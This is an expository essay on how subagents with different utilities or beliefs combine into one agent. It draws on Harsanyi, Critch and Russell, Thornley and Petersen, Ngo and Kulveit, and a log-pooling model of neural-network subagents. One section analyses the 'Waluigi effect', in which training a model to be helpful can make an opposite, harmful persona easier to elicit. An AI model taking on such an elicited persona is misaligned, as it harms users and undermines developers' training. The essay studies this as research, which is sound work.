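If subagents merge, the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem describes the result. Suppose that each member's preferences over gambles meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, that the group's preferences do too, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. Then the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant. According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, but other economists have since proved the theorem in several ways. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that the group's utility is still close to a weighted sum if the group only slightly violates the indifference condition.

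In the earlier example, finishing tonight, napping and sleeping until morning were worth 1, 0.6 and 0 to Work, and 0, 0.7 and 1 to Sleep. If Work and Sleep each have a weight of one half, the nap scores 0.65 and the other two options score 0.5. The nap scores highest whenever Work's weight is between 1/3 and 7/11. Above that range the writer finishes tonight, and below it she sleeps until morning. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out adding up utilities in this way, but Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. The utilities don't determine them either, because Work's and Sleep's aren't on a common scale.

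Harsanyi also assumes that the group has complete preferences, which defenders of the veto committee deny. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) prove a related result without this assumption, for a machine that acts for two people. The machine's policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for the other. If the two people have the same beliefs and the machine can choose between policies at random, then every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of their utilities.

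To see why, we can draw each policy as a point, with each person's expected utility on its own axis. The machine can reach any point on the line between two policies by choosing randomly between them, so the points it can reach form a shape with no dents. The Pareto-optimal policies lie on the upper right edge of this shape. We can draw a straight line through any point on that edge so that the whole shape lies on one side, and the slope of the line gives the weights on each person's utility. So a group that starts without a ranking will still act as if it had one, as long as it chooses a Pareto-optimal policy.

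### Members who disagree about the facts

Fixed weights stop working when the members have different beliefs. Critch and Russell's example is a robot that has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 percent sure that it's red and Bob is 90 percent sure that it's green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet.

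No robot with fixed weights would carry out the bet. To give Alice all of a red cake, it has to value her 30 at least as much as 20 for each of them, so her weight must be at least 2/3. To give Bob all of a green cake, it needs a weight of at least 2/3 for Bob, which leaves at most 1/3 for Alice.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, shows that a Pareto-optimal machine must instead judge how well an action serves each person by that person's own beliefs. After each observation, it must also multiply each person's weight by the probability that person had given to the observation, then rescale the weights.

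Suppose Work and Sleep start with equal weights, and that Work thinks the chance of rain is 0.8 while Sleep thinks it is 0.4. If it rains, their weights become 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which rescale to 2/3 and 1/3. If it stays dry, they become 0.1 and 0.3, which rescale to 1/4 and 3/4. Each expects its own weight to rise to about 0.58 on average, so both would accept the arrangement, even though they can't both be right.

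The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule for updating beliefs, but it changes how much each member's wishes count. After a week of accurate weather forecasts from Work, the writer would work more, even if the weather had nothing to do with her draft. Someone who watched only her choices between work and bed would think her tastes had changed.

The merged agent could still be a utility maximiser, though of a strange kind. Critch and Russell show that a Pareto-optimal machine acts like a single agent that thinks somebody tossed a weighted coin at the beginning of time. If the coin landed heads, the world works as Alice believes and the agent wants what Alice wants; if it landed tails, the same is true of Bob. The agent never sees the coin, but its observations are evidence about how it landed. The starting chance of heads is Alice's initial weight, so the merged agent's "beliefs" partly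 reflect how well Alice bargained.

All this assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and that they are willing to let the machine use two sets of beliefs at once. Economists who require a group to have one set of beliefs and one ordinary utility function have reached much bleaker conclusions. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) shows that even slight differences in members' beliefs can force a group that respects all their unanimous preferences to follow just one member. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) adds a condition about unanimity and finds that the group can respect everyone's preferences only if all the members assign exactly the same probabilities.

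The difficulty comes from what economists call spurious unanimity. Alice and Bob both want the bet on the cake, but only because each thinks the other is wrong about the colour. Anyone with a single opinion about the colour would see that the bet favours one of them at the other's expense. If a mind doesn't have to respect agreements like this, its subagents have less to gain from merging in the way Critch describes.

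### Planning ahead instead of merging

The philosopher Elliott Thornley and the researcher Sami Petersen reject the contract argument because they think an agent can avoid missing out on gains without completing its preferences. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) had already argued that no theorem shows that agents must either maximise expected utility or risk following a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse, by the agent's own preferences, than another it could have followed. For example, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't show that an agent loses anything by violating one of its conditions.

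In reply to Wentworth and Lorell, Thornley blames the committee's losses on the way it makes decisions. Suppose David and John have a mushroom pizza. They can swap it for anchovy and then swap the anchovy for pepperoni, but they can't get pepperoni any other way. If they look only one swap ahead, John vetoes the anchovy and they are stuck with mushroom. If they look two swaps ahead, they see that they can get pepperoni, which they both prefer to mushroom, so they make the first swap.

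Thornley therefore proposes a rule for choosing between whole sequences of trades. The agent rejects a sequence if another available one is at least as good according to all the agent's utility functions and better according to at least one. It chooses arbitrarily among the sequences that remain. David and John don't need a contract to follow this rule, and they still don't rank anchovy against mushroom or pepperoni.

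Wentworth objected that real agents seldom know in advance which trades they will be able to make. Thornley answered that they can treat an uncertain future as a gamble. Suppose John and David might be offered pepperoni once they have anchovy. Keeping the mushroom pizza is worth 2 to John. Accepting the anchovy is worth 1 to him if no offer follows and 3 if one does, so accepting is better for him when the chance of an offer is more than half. It is always better for David. The rule therefore requires them to accept the anchovy when the chance is above half, but allows either choice when it is below half, because they then have no preference.

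This may still seem wrong. If the chance is 40 percent, accepting the anchovy will get them either pepperoni, which they prefer to mushroom, or anchovy, which they don't rank against mushroom. They can't end up with something they like less than mushroom and might end up with something they like more, so perhaps they should accept.

But Thornley shows that this reasoning leads in a circle. Suppose both of them like free drinks, but not enough to settle their disagreement over pepperoni and anchovy. They can have pepperoni and one drink, or a coin toss that gives them pepperoni and no drink on heads, or anchovy and two drinks on tails. Pepperoni and one drink is better on heads, and neither is better on tails, so by this reasoning they should prefer it to the toss. But they should also prefer the toss to anchovy and one drink, because the toss is better on tails and neither is better on heads.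 Together, these preferences imply that they should prefer pepperoni and one drink to anchovy and one drink. The same argument with the toppings reversed implies the opposite. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson 2025) examines a related principle for comparing gambles, so philosophers are still working out what counts as a dominated choice for agents like these.

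If Thornley is right, the pressure to merge disappears. An agent that can foresee a gain can plan to take it without changing its preferences, and one that can't foresee it won't know that it missed anything, so it won't be motivated to change them either. That leaves the case Wentworth and Lorell mention, in which a far-sighted designer or evolution shapes a short-sighted agent.

Even then, complete preferences don't always help. Suppose the agent doesn't rank A against B. Half the time, choosing B would later let it swap B for an improved A, and the other half, choosing A would later let it swap A for an improved B. Whether it always chooses A, always chooses B, or mixes the two, it misses an improvement half the time. So the designer gains nothing by giving it a preference unless one of the situations is more common.

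*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) generalises the reply with a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent may follow any plan that is acceptable according to its preferences and wasn't worse than any plan it could have followed earlier. Petersen proves that an agent using this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain that it could have foreseen. The proofs cover decisions with uncertain outcomes and don't depend on how many choices the agent faces.

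The rule also makes the agent's choices depend on its past. Suppose David and John could have had pepperoni but chose anchovy, and now somebody offers to swap the anchovy for mushroom. They don't rank anchovy against mushroom, but they have to refuse, because mushroom is worse than the pepperoni they turned down.

### Whether the agent has merged anyway

Wentworth replies to Petersen that an agent like this has in effect completed its preferences, because once it has picked a plan, it behaves as if it had whatever complete preferences fit the plan. Critch and Russell's geometric argument supports this reply. If an agent foresees every choice it will ever face, can choose between plans at random, and chooses a plan for its whole life that passes up no gains, then one set of weights for its utility functions will fit everything it does.

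Petersen thinks this confuses what an agent chooses with what it was willing to choose. A mule that can't compare hay with water may set off towards the hay. We can then predict where it will end up, but it was just as willing to set off towards the water. If we put it in the same position again, it might go to the water, whereas a mule that preferred hay would choose the hay every time.

Petersen concedes that an agent can lose some of its freedom when it discovers unforeseen options, as David and John did when they had to refuse the mushroom, but proves a limit to this loss. Suppose the options fall into separate classes, and the agent ranks any two options in the same class but never ranks options from different classes. Then the number of options among which it can still choose arbitrarily is always at least the number of classes. This result doesn't apply to David and John, because they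 rank cheese and sausage against everything, so their pizzas don't divide into such classes.

Thornley and Petersen reject the assumption that an agent without a preference between two things will refuse to swap them, even when the swap is a step towards something better. Wentworth instead rejects the assumption that an agent still has a gap in its preferences if it would have been willing to follow a different plan. Their disagreement is close to the old one about whether preferences are patterns in choice or states of mind. An agent that lives only once and follows one plan may leave no evidence of a gap on a strictly choice-based account, but on a mental-state account it can have a gap that it never shows.

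The contract argument is stronger against some agents than others. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a machine with several utility functions that takes no action when they disagree. This machine is closer to the veto committee than to Petersen's agent, so a designer who wanted it to get more done would have a reason to complete its preferences. A designer would have much less reason to complete the preferences of Petersen's agent.

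*Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) uses Petersen's result to argue that AI systems can avoid exploitation without having preferences about every possible state of the world. It also argues that being a utility maximiser rules out very little behaviour, because a utility function can take an agent's past actions into account. Even a robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that scores twitching highest. Soares's description of Alice and Bob's market as a single agent also depends on how the options are defined. Soares says the market ranks ways of dividing the peppers and mushrooms between Alice and Bob, not the total amounts of each.

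## The view that agents are coalitions at every scale

The argument about merging assumes that the members have utility functions and is about what happens to the group. But Work may have parts of its own that disagree, and the writer may belong to a family or a company that we could also describe as an agent. Some researchers therefore want a scale-free theory, which would apply in the same form to parts, people and groups. They think that a complex agent is a coalition and that most of its members are coalitions too.

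### Kulveit's requirements

Game theory works well for relations between agents at the same level, such as two people or two countries. In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group in Prague on complex systems, thinks we have nothing as good for relations between an agent and the agents it is made of, such as a company and the departments or people in it. He thinks our position is similar to the one before game theory, when generals, gamblers and moralists all knew something about threats and cooperation, but few people suspected that mathematics could describe what they knew.

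Kulveit uses Dennett's intentional stance to decide what counts as an agent, and wants a theory of systems in which the stance is useful at two or more levels at once. The higher level can be less powerful than the lower one. For example, a university's Tea Appreciation Society has some agency, but much less than its student members.

Kulveit sets three requirements for the theory. It should use the same type of mathematical object at every level, so that combining agents produces another agent. It should be able to describe real situations, including conflicts between levels. And its objects should have something like beliefs and goals.

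Existing theories don't fully describe agents made of other agents. Voting theory describes how agents reach a decision or a contract, but not how they form a larger agent. Cartesian frames, Scott Garrabrant's mathematical framework for separating an agent from its environment, represent what agents can do but not what they want. In Daniel Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Kulveit says that markets come closer, because traders affect the market and the market affects the traders. But traders only buy and sell, whereas people in a company also advise one another and make private deals. Traders who reason badly may also lose their money and drop out, which would make a market a poor model of a mind in which weaker desires still count.

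Kulveit's hardest case is a cult. Its members seem to lose some of their agency to the group, but comparing utility functions wouldn't reveal this, because the members now want what the cult wants and approve of what they are doing. By contrast, belonging to a family that works well makes each member more able to get what they want. Kulveit would like a theory that can express this difference, as well as goals that one level has about another, such as a company wanting its employees to be more loyal.

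### Sharing a cake

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher formerly at OpenAI, proposed a theory of this kind in 2025 called coalitional agency. He starts from Harsanyi's theorem, which requires utility maximisers that merge to maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, and argues that this rule is too inflexible.

Suppose Alice and Bob each get utility in exact proportion to how much cake they eat. The merged agent gives the whole cake to whoever has the larger weight, because every slice adds more to the total when that person eats it. If their weights are equal, the merged agent is indifferent between all ways of dividing the cake, and any slight extra benefit from giving it all to one of them would lead it to do so. Alice and Bob could toss a coin for the cake, but a utility maximiser can't prefer a toss to both of its outcomes, and whoever lost would want to back out.

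This example depends on the shape of the utility functions. If utility were the square root of the amount eaten, a merged agent that gave Alice twice Bob's weight would give her 80 percent of the cake and Bob 20 percent. One commenter pointed out that if Alice's utility is proportional to cake, she has no objection to gambling. She and Bob could agree to give each cake to whoever is cheaper to supply, and both could expect more cake than before. Ngo accepted this but replied that the deal fails when bargaining is less than ideal. Each would have a reason to lie about costs, and anyone who found out that no more cake was coming would have a reason to leave.

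Garrabrant responds to such cases by rejecting independence, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. If giving Alice the cake is exactly as good as giving it to Bob, independence implies that a coin toss between the two is no better than either. But someone who values fairness may well think the toss is better. Garrabrant argues that rational agents should be able to commit to a value like fairness through an agreement, or even through one they would have made.

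One way to do this is to multiply Alice's and Bob's expected utilities instead of adding them, as John Nash did in his theory of bargaining. If a whole cake is worth 1, giving it all to one person scores 0, while a coin toss and an equal split both score 1/4. But an agent that reapplied this rule at every moment would never hand over the cake. Once the coin had landed in Alice's favour, another toss would score higher than giving her the cake. The agent has to remember the first toss and act on its result, much as Petersen's agent has to remember the pepperoni it turned down.

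### Procedures that reward honesty

A merged agent must also know its members' utilities before it can combine them. Usually it can only ask the members, who may lie. Ngo therefore expects agents that can't check one another's honesty to agree on an incentive-compatible procedure, in which each participant does best by being honest.

Ngo's example is the rule that one person cuts the cake and the other chooses a piece. Alice cuts evenly because she expects Bob to take the better piece. But even this rule rewards honesty only if Alice doesn't know Bob's tastes. Suppose half the cake is chocolate and half is vanilla, Alice likes both equally, and she knows that Bob cares only about chocolate. She can put slightly more than half of the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. Bob will take the first piece, leaving her almost three quarters of the cake.

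Subagents could also each take charge of one type of decision, take turns at random, vote between pairs of options, or let one of them choose who decides. They would bargain over how to make decisions rather than over the decisions themselves, because they can't foresee every situation they will face. Some of these procedures have familiar problems. For example, putting each subagent in charge of one type of decision can lead to the circular preferences that Sen discovered.

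A group using such a procedure may not have any preferences as a group. Alice and Bob both want cake, but nothing in the rule that one cuts and the other chooses corresponds to a belief or a goal. Ngo admits that most procedures turn the members' beliefs and goals into a decision without having any of their own. They therefore don't meet Kulveit's requirement that a combination of agents should be another agent.

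### Markets, auctions and votes

To find a procedure that does have beliefs and goals, Ngo turns to active inference, a theory from neuroscience developed by Karl Friston and others. According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. When a prediction is wrong, the brain can either revise it or make it come true. If I predict that I will be holding a cup of tea and my hand is empty, I can give up the prediction or pick up the cup. Predictions that are very hard to revise work as goals.

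Ngo defines a subagent within such a system as a cluster of beliefs and goals that are roughly consistent with one another. The more consistency we require, the smaller and more numerous the subagents become, from ones as large as an ideology to ones perhaps concerned with a single object.

The usual way to combine conflicting predictions is to average them, giving more weight to the more confident ones. But subagents can manipulate an average. Suppose Work thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the writer can finish by two in the morning, and Sleep thinks the chance is 30 percent. A simple average is 50 percent. If Work pretends to be certain, the average rises to 65 percent, which is closer to what Work believes.

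Ngo would replace this average with a prediction market. Suppose a ticket costs 50 cents and pays $1 if the writer finishes by two. Work expects to make 20 cents by buying one, and Sleep expects to make the same by selling one. Each would expect to lose money by betting against its own beliefs. Traders can also profit from inconsistent prices. If tickets for "she finishes" and "she doesn't finish" together cost more than a dollar, a trader can sell both at a profit until the total falls to a dollar.

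A market is less suitable for choosing plans. A trader can profit by predicting any single step of a plan, but carrying out the plan requires one subagent to control every step. Ngo therefore suggests an auction, in which subagents bid for the right to carry out their plans and the winner receives the resulting reward. A subagent that exaggerates how good its plan is will pay more than it gets back. Filan points out that in an existing model of this kind, every bidder receives an allowance, so even one that has been unlucky a million times can eventually bid again. This would help with Kulveit's worry about weaker traders dropping out.

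Neither method works for values, because no later event settles whether a value was correct. Here Ngo borrows from Toby Newberry and Toby Ord, who model moral decisions as a parliament that uses random-ballot voting. Each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. Since the result is a lottery and not a ranking, Arrow's theorem doesn't apply.

The lottery gives members a reason to compromise. Work and Sleep, for example, both preferred the nap to a coin toss between their favourites. If each has half the votes, they can both gain by switching their votes to the nap. Ngo thinks many deals like this would build larger coalitions out of smaller ones.

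But the deals also make honesty less attractive. A voter who can't bargain has no reason to vote for anything except its favourite, but one who can may start with an extreme demand so that others will offer it something to give the demand up. Because of this problem, which Ngo acknowledges, the procedure is not fully incentive-compatible in the part that supplies its goals.

Ngo suggests calling the market's prices the coalition's beliefs and the result of the vote its goals. The coalition would judge a plan by how closely the plan's expected outcome matched the result of the vote. These names would be justified only if new evidence changed the prices and a change in the vote changed which plans the coalition carried out, no matter which members had proposed them. If a rich bidder could carry out its plans regardless of the vote, we would do better to attribute the goals to that bidder.

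Ngo conjectures that utility maximisers who bargained over procedures would often settle on one like this. Critch's result about shifting weights gives the conjecture some support, since members whose influence depends on the accuracy of their predictions are in effect betting against one another. But Critch's machine applies the members' true utilities and beliefs, so the result doesn't show how members who can lie could reach such a procedure.

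### Whether a coalition would last

In an earlier essay, *Coalitional agency* (2024), Ngo treats an agent's goals as subagents that understand their situation, protect themselves and make agreements with one another. Nothing outside the agent enforces these agreements, and as the agent learns more, it may find its younger self's promises foolish and burdensome. Ngo hopes the coalition will be held together by a kind of symmetry, in which if I break my past self's promises, I can expect my future self to break mine. This gives subagents that care about the future a reason to be loyal, but it gives no such reason to a short-sighted subagent, like the motive to party in the hangover example.

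One critic argues that coalitions are unstable because the members could choose a leader at random and become an ordinary utility maximiser. Ngo replies that this would waste most of the possible gains. Work and Sleep, for instance, would both do better by agreeing on the nap. This is a good reason not to choose a leader at random, but it isn't a reason to stay a coalition, because a merged agent that gave Work and Sleep equal weights would also choose the nap.

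The same critic cites the Portuguese man o' war, which looks like a jellyfish but is a colony of small organisms. Some form the float, and others sting, digest or reproduce. They cooperate so closely that we can predict the colony as if it were one animal, and the critic expects the subagents of any highly optimised agent to become mere parts of it in the same way. Ngo thinks this would happen only to an agent that could plan in the real world as precisely as the best chess programs plan in chess, and that any less capable agent needs parts that can object to a plan without understanding it. For example, one subagent might devise a clever, convoluted plan, and another might find no flaw in it but warn that such plans usually fail.

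That is a good reason for an agent to consider several points of view, but a single agent can do this. Another commenter points out that a single agent could consult other agents, real or imagined, and do whatever a coalition of them would endorse. From the outside, we might not be able to tell such an agent from a coalition.

If every agent were a coalition of agents, the division would never end. Some simple agents also don't seem to be coalitions. A basic chess program, for example, searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions by a fixed rule. Ngo accepts that the division ends with subagents that have very narrow jobs. One might exist only to pick up a cup in the next second, with a utility of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if it doesn't, and −10 if it knocks the cup over. So the theory still relies, at the lowest level, on the utility maximisers it was supposed to replace.

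The most common complaint is that the theory has too little mathematics to be tested. Ngo calls it vague and tentative, and Kulveit describes the search for a formal theory as a moonshot. One reader of Kulveit's essay proposed a simple test for whether a group has an intention: a decision is intentional if some belief and some utility function would make it the single best decision available. Suppose two people can each choose heads, choose tails or toss a coin, and both toss. Each may have had a good reason, since tossing is the best choice against an opponent who would guess any definite choice. But the pair has no opponent, and no utility function makes a toss better than both of its outcomes. By this test, each person acted intentionally but the pair didn't. If both had made definite choices, the pair could have intended the result as well.

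### Agents as probability distributions

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) develop a much fuller mathematical model in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over a finite list of outcomes. As in active inference, the agent favours outcomes it gives high probability. Its utility for an outcome is the natural logarithm of that probability, called the log score. They choose this measure because developers train language models to give high log scores to real text.

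The model combines agents by logarithmic pooling. For each outcome, it raises each member's probability to the power of that member's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is equivalent to taking a weighted average of the members' log scores and converting it back into a distribution. Any member can veto an outcome by giving it a probability of zero. Because the result is also a probability distribution, the model meets Kulveit's requirement that agents at every level should be the same type of object.

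A member's welfare gap is its expected log score under the pool minus its expected log score under its own distribution. If the gap is positive, the member gains by joining.

For example, suppose Alice and Bob choose dinner together, with equal weights. They agree about pizza, but Alice sometimes likes curry and can't stand sushi, while Bob sometimes likes sushi and can't stand curry.

| | Curry | Sushi | Pizza |
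|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.300 | 0.001 | 0.699 |
| Bob | 0.001 | 0.300 | 0.699 |
| Pool | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.953 |

For curry, we multiply 0.300 by 0.001 and take the square root, which gives 0.017. Sushi also gets 0.017, and pizza stays at 0.699. We divide each by their total, 0.734, to get the pool. Alice's log scores are −1.204 for curry, −6.908 for sushi and −0.358 for pizza. Her expected score rises from −0.618 under her own probabilities to −0.533 under the pool. Bob's rises by the same amount.

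They gain because each of them nearly vetoes the other's second choice, so they get pizza almost every time. If they were more tolerant, with distributions of (0.30, 0.05, 0.65) and (0.05, 0.30, 0.65), curry and sushi would each have a probability of 0.137 in the pool, and both expected scores would fall from −0.791 to −0.888.

### When everyone can gain

Lee and colleagues prove that two agents with different distributions can't both gain if there are only two outcomes, because the pool's probability for the first outcome lies between the members' probabilities. If one member gives it 0.9 and the other gives it 0.6, equal weights produce 0.79. The second member gains because its preferred outcome becomes more likely, and the first loses. If the members prefer different outcomes, both lose. For example, if Work gives finishing tonight a probability of 0.8 and Sleep gives it 0.2, the pool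 gives it 0.5, so each expects its preferred outcome less often than before.

This example also shows that logarithmic pooling isn't incentive-compatible. If Work falsely reports a probability of 0.99, the pool's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.83. The model uses the members' true distributions, so it leaves out the problem that led Ngo to markets and auctions.

For any number of members and any weights, some distributions over three or more outcomes let every member gain, as long as no member has all the weight. The proof uses agents like Alice and Bob, who agree on a favourite and each have a second choice that the others almost rule out. But if each member is almost certain of a different outcome and no weight is close to zero, at least one member loses.

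When a group uses linear pooling, which averages its members' probabilities, no member can gain unless another loses. Linear pooling is the same as choosing a member at random and letting that member decide. In the dinner example, it gives curry and sushi a probability of about 0.15 each, and Alice's expected score falls from −0.618 to −1.471. The general proof is that the average of different distributions is more spread out than those distributions are on average, which lowers the members' average score.

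Without deals, random-ballot voting in Ngo's parliament also chooses a member at random and follows its wishes. By this result, if the members draw their votes from their own distributions, they can't all gain. The parliament's benefits therefore have to come from the deals that make honest voting less attractive.

### Splitting an agent into subagents

A scale-free theory should also let us divide agents further. Lee and colleagues prove that we can split any distribution that gives every outcome some chance into as many different subagents as we like. We can also choose some of them in advance. Suppose the writer finishes tonight with probability 0.2, naps with probability 0.5 and sleeps until morning with probability 0.3. If we claim that half of her is a subagent with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, we can always find another half that makes up the difference, here with probabilities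 of roughly 0.04, 0.71 and 0.25. So we can't tell from her behaviour which subagents she has. Kalai and colleagues found a similar problem with explaining choices by multiple selves.

Requiring every member to gain rules out some of these splits. We usually can't meet this requirement by making several slightly altered copies of the whole. Members of a successful coalition have to differ substantially from the whole. But if a distribution splits into members that all gain, any distribution close enough to it does too.

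Splitting a member doesn't change the pool, as long as its subagents combine to give the original member and share its weight. But it can change who gains. Suppose Alice consists of two equal subagents, one fonder of curry and one fonder of pizza:

| | Curry | Sushi | Pizza | Expected score alone | Expected score in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.300 | 0.001 | 0.699 | −0.618 | −0.533 |
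| Alice's curry subagent | 0.809 | 0.003 | 0.188 | −0.502 | −1.735 |
| Alice's pizza subagent | 0.041 | 0.0001 | 0.959 | −0.173 | −0.325 |

Alice gains from eating with Bob, but both of her subagents lose. The curry subagent hardly ever gets curry. The pizza subagent gets pizza about as often as before, but it hates sushi even more than Alice does and now has to eat it 2.4 percent of the time. Lee and colleagues prove that an agent can gain while one of its subagents loses, and they describe someone who fits in well with a productive group although her desire to sleep does not. The theory is not scale-free in this respect, because a coalition can benefit all its members while harming every subagent of one of them.

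### Luigi and Waluigi

Lee and colleagues apply their model to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model to have a good trait can make it easier for users to bring out the opposite trait. The effect is named after the villainous counterpart of the video game character Luigi. In their model, Luigi is a helpful subagent, and Waluigi is a subagent whose log scores tend to move in the opposite direction from Luigi's. Training changes the subagents' weights but not their distributions.

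The theorem concerns a small increase in Luigi's weight that leaves the pool almost unchanged. To cancel Luigi's extra influence, either opposing subagents must gain weight or subagents that favour the same outcomes as Luigi must lose it.

For example, suppose Luigi gives a helpful answer with probability 0.8, Waluigi with probability 0.2 and a neutral subagent with probability 0.5. Their weights are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, so the pool gives a helpful answer with probability 0.5. If we raise Luigi's weight to 0.3 and lower the neutral subagent's weight by the same amount, that probability rises to 0.53. To keep it at 0.5, we have to raise Waluigi's weight to 0.3 as well.

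Waluigi's weight grows in this example only because we didn't let the model become more helpful. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, but they are usually training it to change something. If the permitted change is large enough to allow for Luigi's extra weight, the theorem doesn't require Waluigi's weight to grow.

The special case that Lee and colleagues emphasise also contains a mistake. They assume that Waluigi is the only opposing subagent and that none of the others loses weight, and conclude that Waluigi must gain weight if the pool changes little enough. But the weights add up to 1. If Luigi gains weight and no subagent except Waluigi may lose any, Waluigi has to lose weight, so these conditions cannot all hold. We can repair the result by letting neutral subagents lose weight, as in the example.

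In a second theorem, Lee and colleagues show that, with the same small, fixed amount of change to a model, developers can reduce the chance of harmful outcomes further by first bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it than by only reinforcing Luigi. This holds if Waluigi adds a way of changing the model that wasn't available before and that affects the chance of harm. But the proof would work equally well for a new helpful subagent that met the same conditions, and it leaves out the drawbacks and dangers of bringing out Waluigi. Lee and colleagues use the two names for components of a mathematical description, which need not match any circuit or be interpretable, and they don't claim to have found either character inside a real model.

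### Whether a probability distribution is a preference

All these results treat a high probability as a sign that an agent favours an outcome. But a forecaster who thinks rain is likely may hope for sunshine. Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. If the world doesn't match my belief, I should change the belief, but if it doesn't match my desire, I try to change the world. Filan raises this problem for active inference. If I predict I will see a cup and there isn't one in front of me, I shouldn't be able to satisfy my desire by looking at a picture of a cup.

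Kulveit replies that some predictions are fixed. If my body temperature drops, I can't just start predicting a lower one, because evolution has made me keep predicting a normal temperature, so I act to restore it. I can then learn other predictions that work as goals, such as that I will be wearing a sweater when I go out in the cold. Without fixed predictions, the system would mostly try to make its surroundings more predictable. On this account, whether a prediction is a preference depends on how the agent responds when the prediction fails. A probability distribution doesn't contain this information, so the same distribution could describe a preference or a forecast.

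Representing an agent as a distribution also rules out incomplete preferences. Any two outcomes have either equal or unequal probabilities, so the log scores always imply indifference or a strict preference. The model therefore cannot represent Wentworth's pizza agent.

Another difficulty is that the agents in the model don't act as their own utilities recommend. Alice would get her highest expected log score, −0.358, by eating pizza every night, which she could do by herself. With Bob she gets only −0.533. She gains from the pool mainly because it makes her dinners less random. Lee and colleagues' proof about splitting even uses an agent that gains by pooling with a more extreme version of itself, which involves no compromise between different interests.

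We could instead suppose that Alice values variety, and that her distribution describes the mixture of dinners she likes best. The standard way to model this is to score each distribution over dinners by her expected log score plus the distribution's entropy, a measure of how spread out it is. Her own distribution then scores zero, and every other distribution scores less. She can therefore never gain by joining anyone whose tastes would change what she eats. So the model's main positive result, that everyone can gain when there are at least three outcomes, depends on giving agents a utility function that their own behaviour does not maximise.

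Kulveit's reply suggests a way to tell whether a part like Work has a preference. Suppose Work gives a high probability to the writer finishing her draft tonight, and she learns that her computer lost the last three pages. If the probability falls, Work was making a forecast. If it stays high and she finds herself looking for a backup, or remembering that an old rival never misses a deadline, Work has at least the beginnings of a goal. To find a preference, we would also have to see which of two outcomes Work gave up when it couldn't bring about both.

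## What determines the goal of a layered system

The members of a coalition can keep pursuing their own goals, which makes it hard to tell what the coalition's goal is. Employees, for example, don't always act in their company's interests, so the company won't perfectly maximise shareholder value. At a machine learning conference, the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell asked Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, whether we could still infer from a company's behaviour and internal structure that shareholder value was its true goal. Armstrong first objected that the employees have goals too, then tried to make the problem precise with a much simpler system.

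### A robot that turns on the radio

Armstrong imagines a robot that has to move box A into storage, but box B is in the way. Its program has layers. The top layer plans to grip A, a lower layer works out that B has to move first, and the layer below that has the job of gripping B. This bottom layer turns on the radio before it grips B. The robot then moves B aside, returns to A and puts it in storage.

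The bottom layer might be running either of two programs:

| | Mistaken program | Music program |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The robot is holding B | The robot is holding B, and a variable called "Enjoyment" is true |
| Expected effect of the radio | The robot will be holding B | "Enjoyment" will be true |
| Expected effect of closing the gripper | The robot will be holding B | The robot will be holding B |

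Each program keeps trying plans until it reaches its goal. The mistaken program turns on the radio, perhaps because the radio's vibrations once shook B loose. It finds that the robot still isn't holding B, then closes the gripper. The music program turns on the radio for "Enjoyment" and then closes the gripper. Anyone watching would see the same thing in both cases.

The two programs would behave differently if the radio were broken. The mistaken program would try the switch, grip B and hand control back to the layers above. The music program would also grip B, but it could not achieve the other half of its goal, so as written it would keep trying forever.

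Armstrong says that with the mistaken program, the robot has the goal of storing A and makes one error along the way. With the music program, he says, the bottom layer is a subagent whose preferences differ from the rest of the system's, and turning on the radio is sensible for it. This reading depends on what "Enjoyment" stands for, since a programmer could rename the variable without changing the robot's behavior. The layer also has two targets but doesn't rank them, because its program requires both.

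The whole robot's goal is harder to determine. With the music program, it could be to store A, to play the radio, or a mixture of the two, and Armstrong concludes that the goal is underspecified. The same structure could describe an employee who puts on music while following a manager's instructions, or a brain module that the rest of the brain would rather be without. Armstrong would judge these cases partly by how much the layer resembles an independent being and how much "Enjoyment" resembles real enjoyment. These resemblances are good reasons to care about the layer's wishes, but they don't make those wishes the wishes of the whole robot.

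### Preferences about preferences

A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have or act on, and Armstrong thinks a system's meta-preferences can narrow down its goal. Suppose the robot also has a module that reviews its performance and repeatedly recommends deleting the "Enjoyment" goal. That is a reason to say that the robot's goal is to store A and that the music is noise. A company's legal and personnel departments, by contrast, may protect decent working conditions even when these cost shareholders money, which is a reason to count the employees' welfare among the company's goals.

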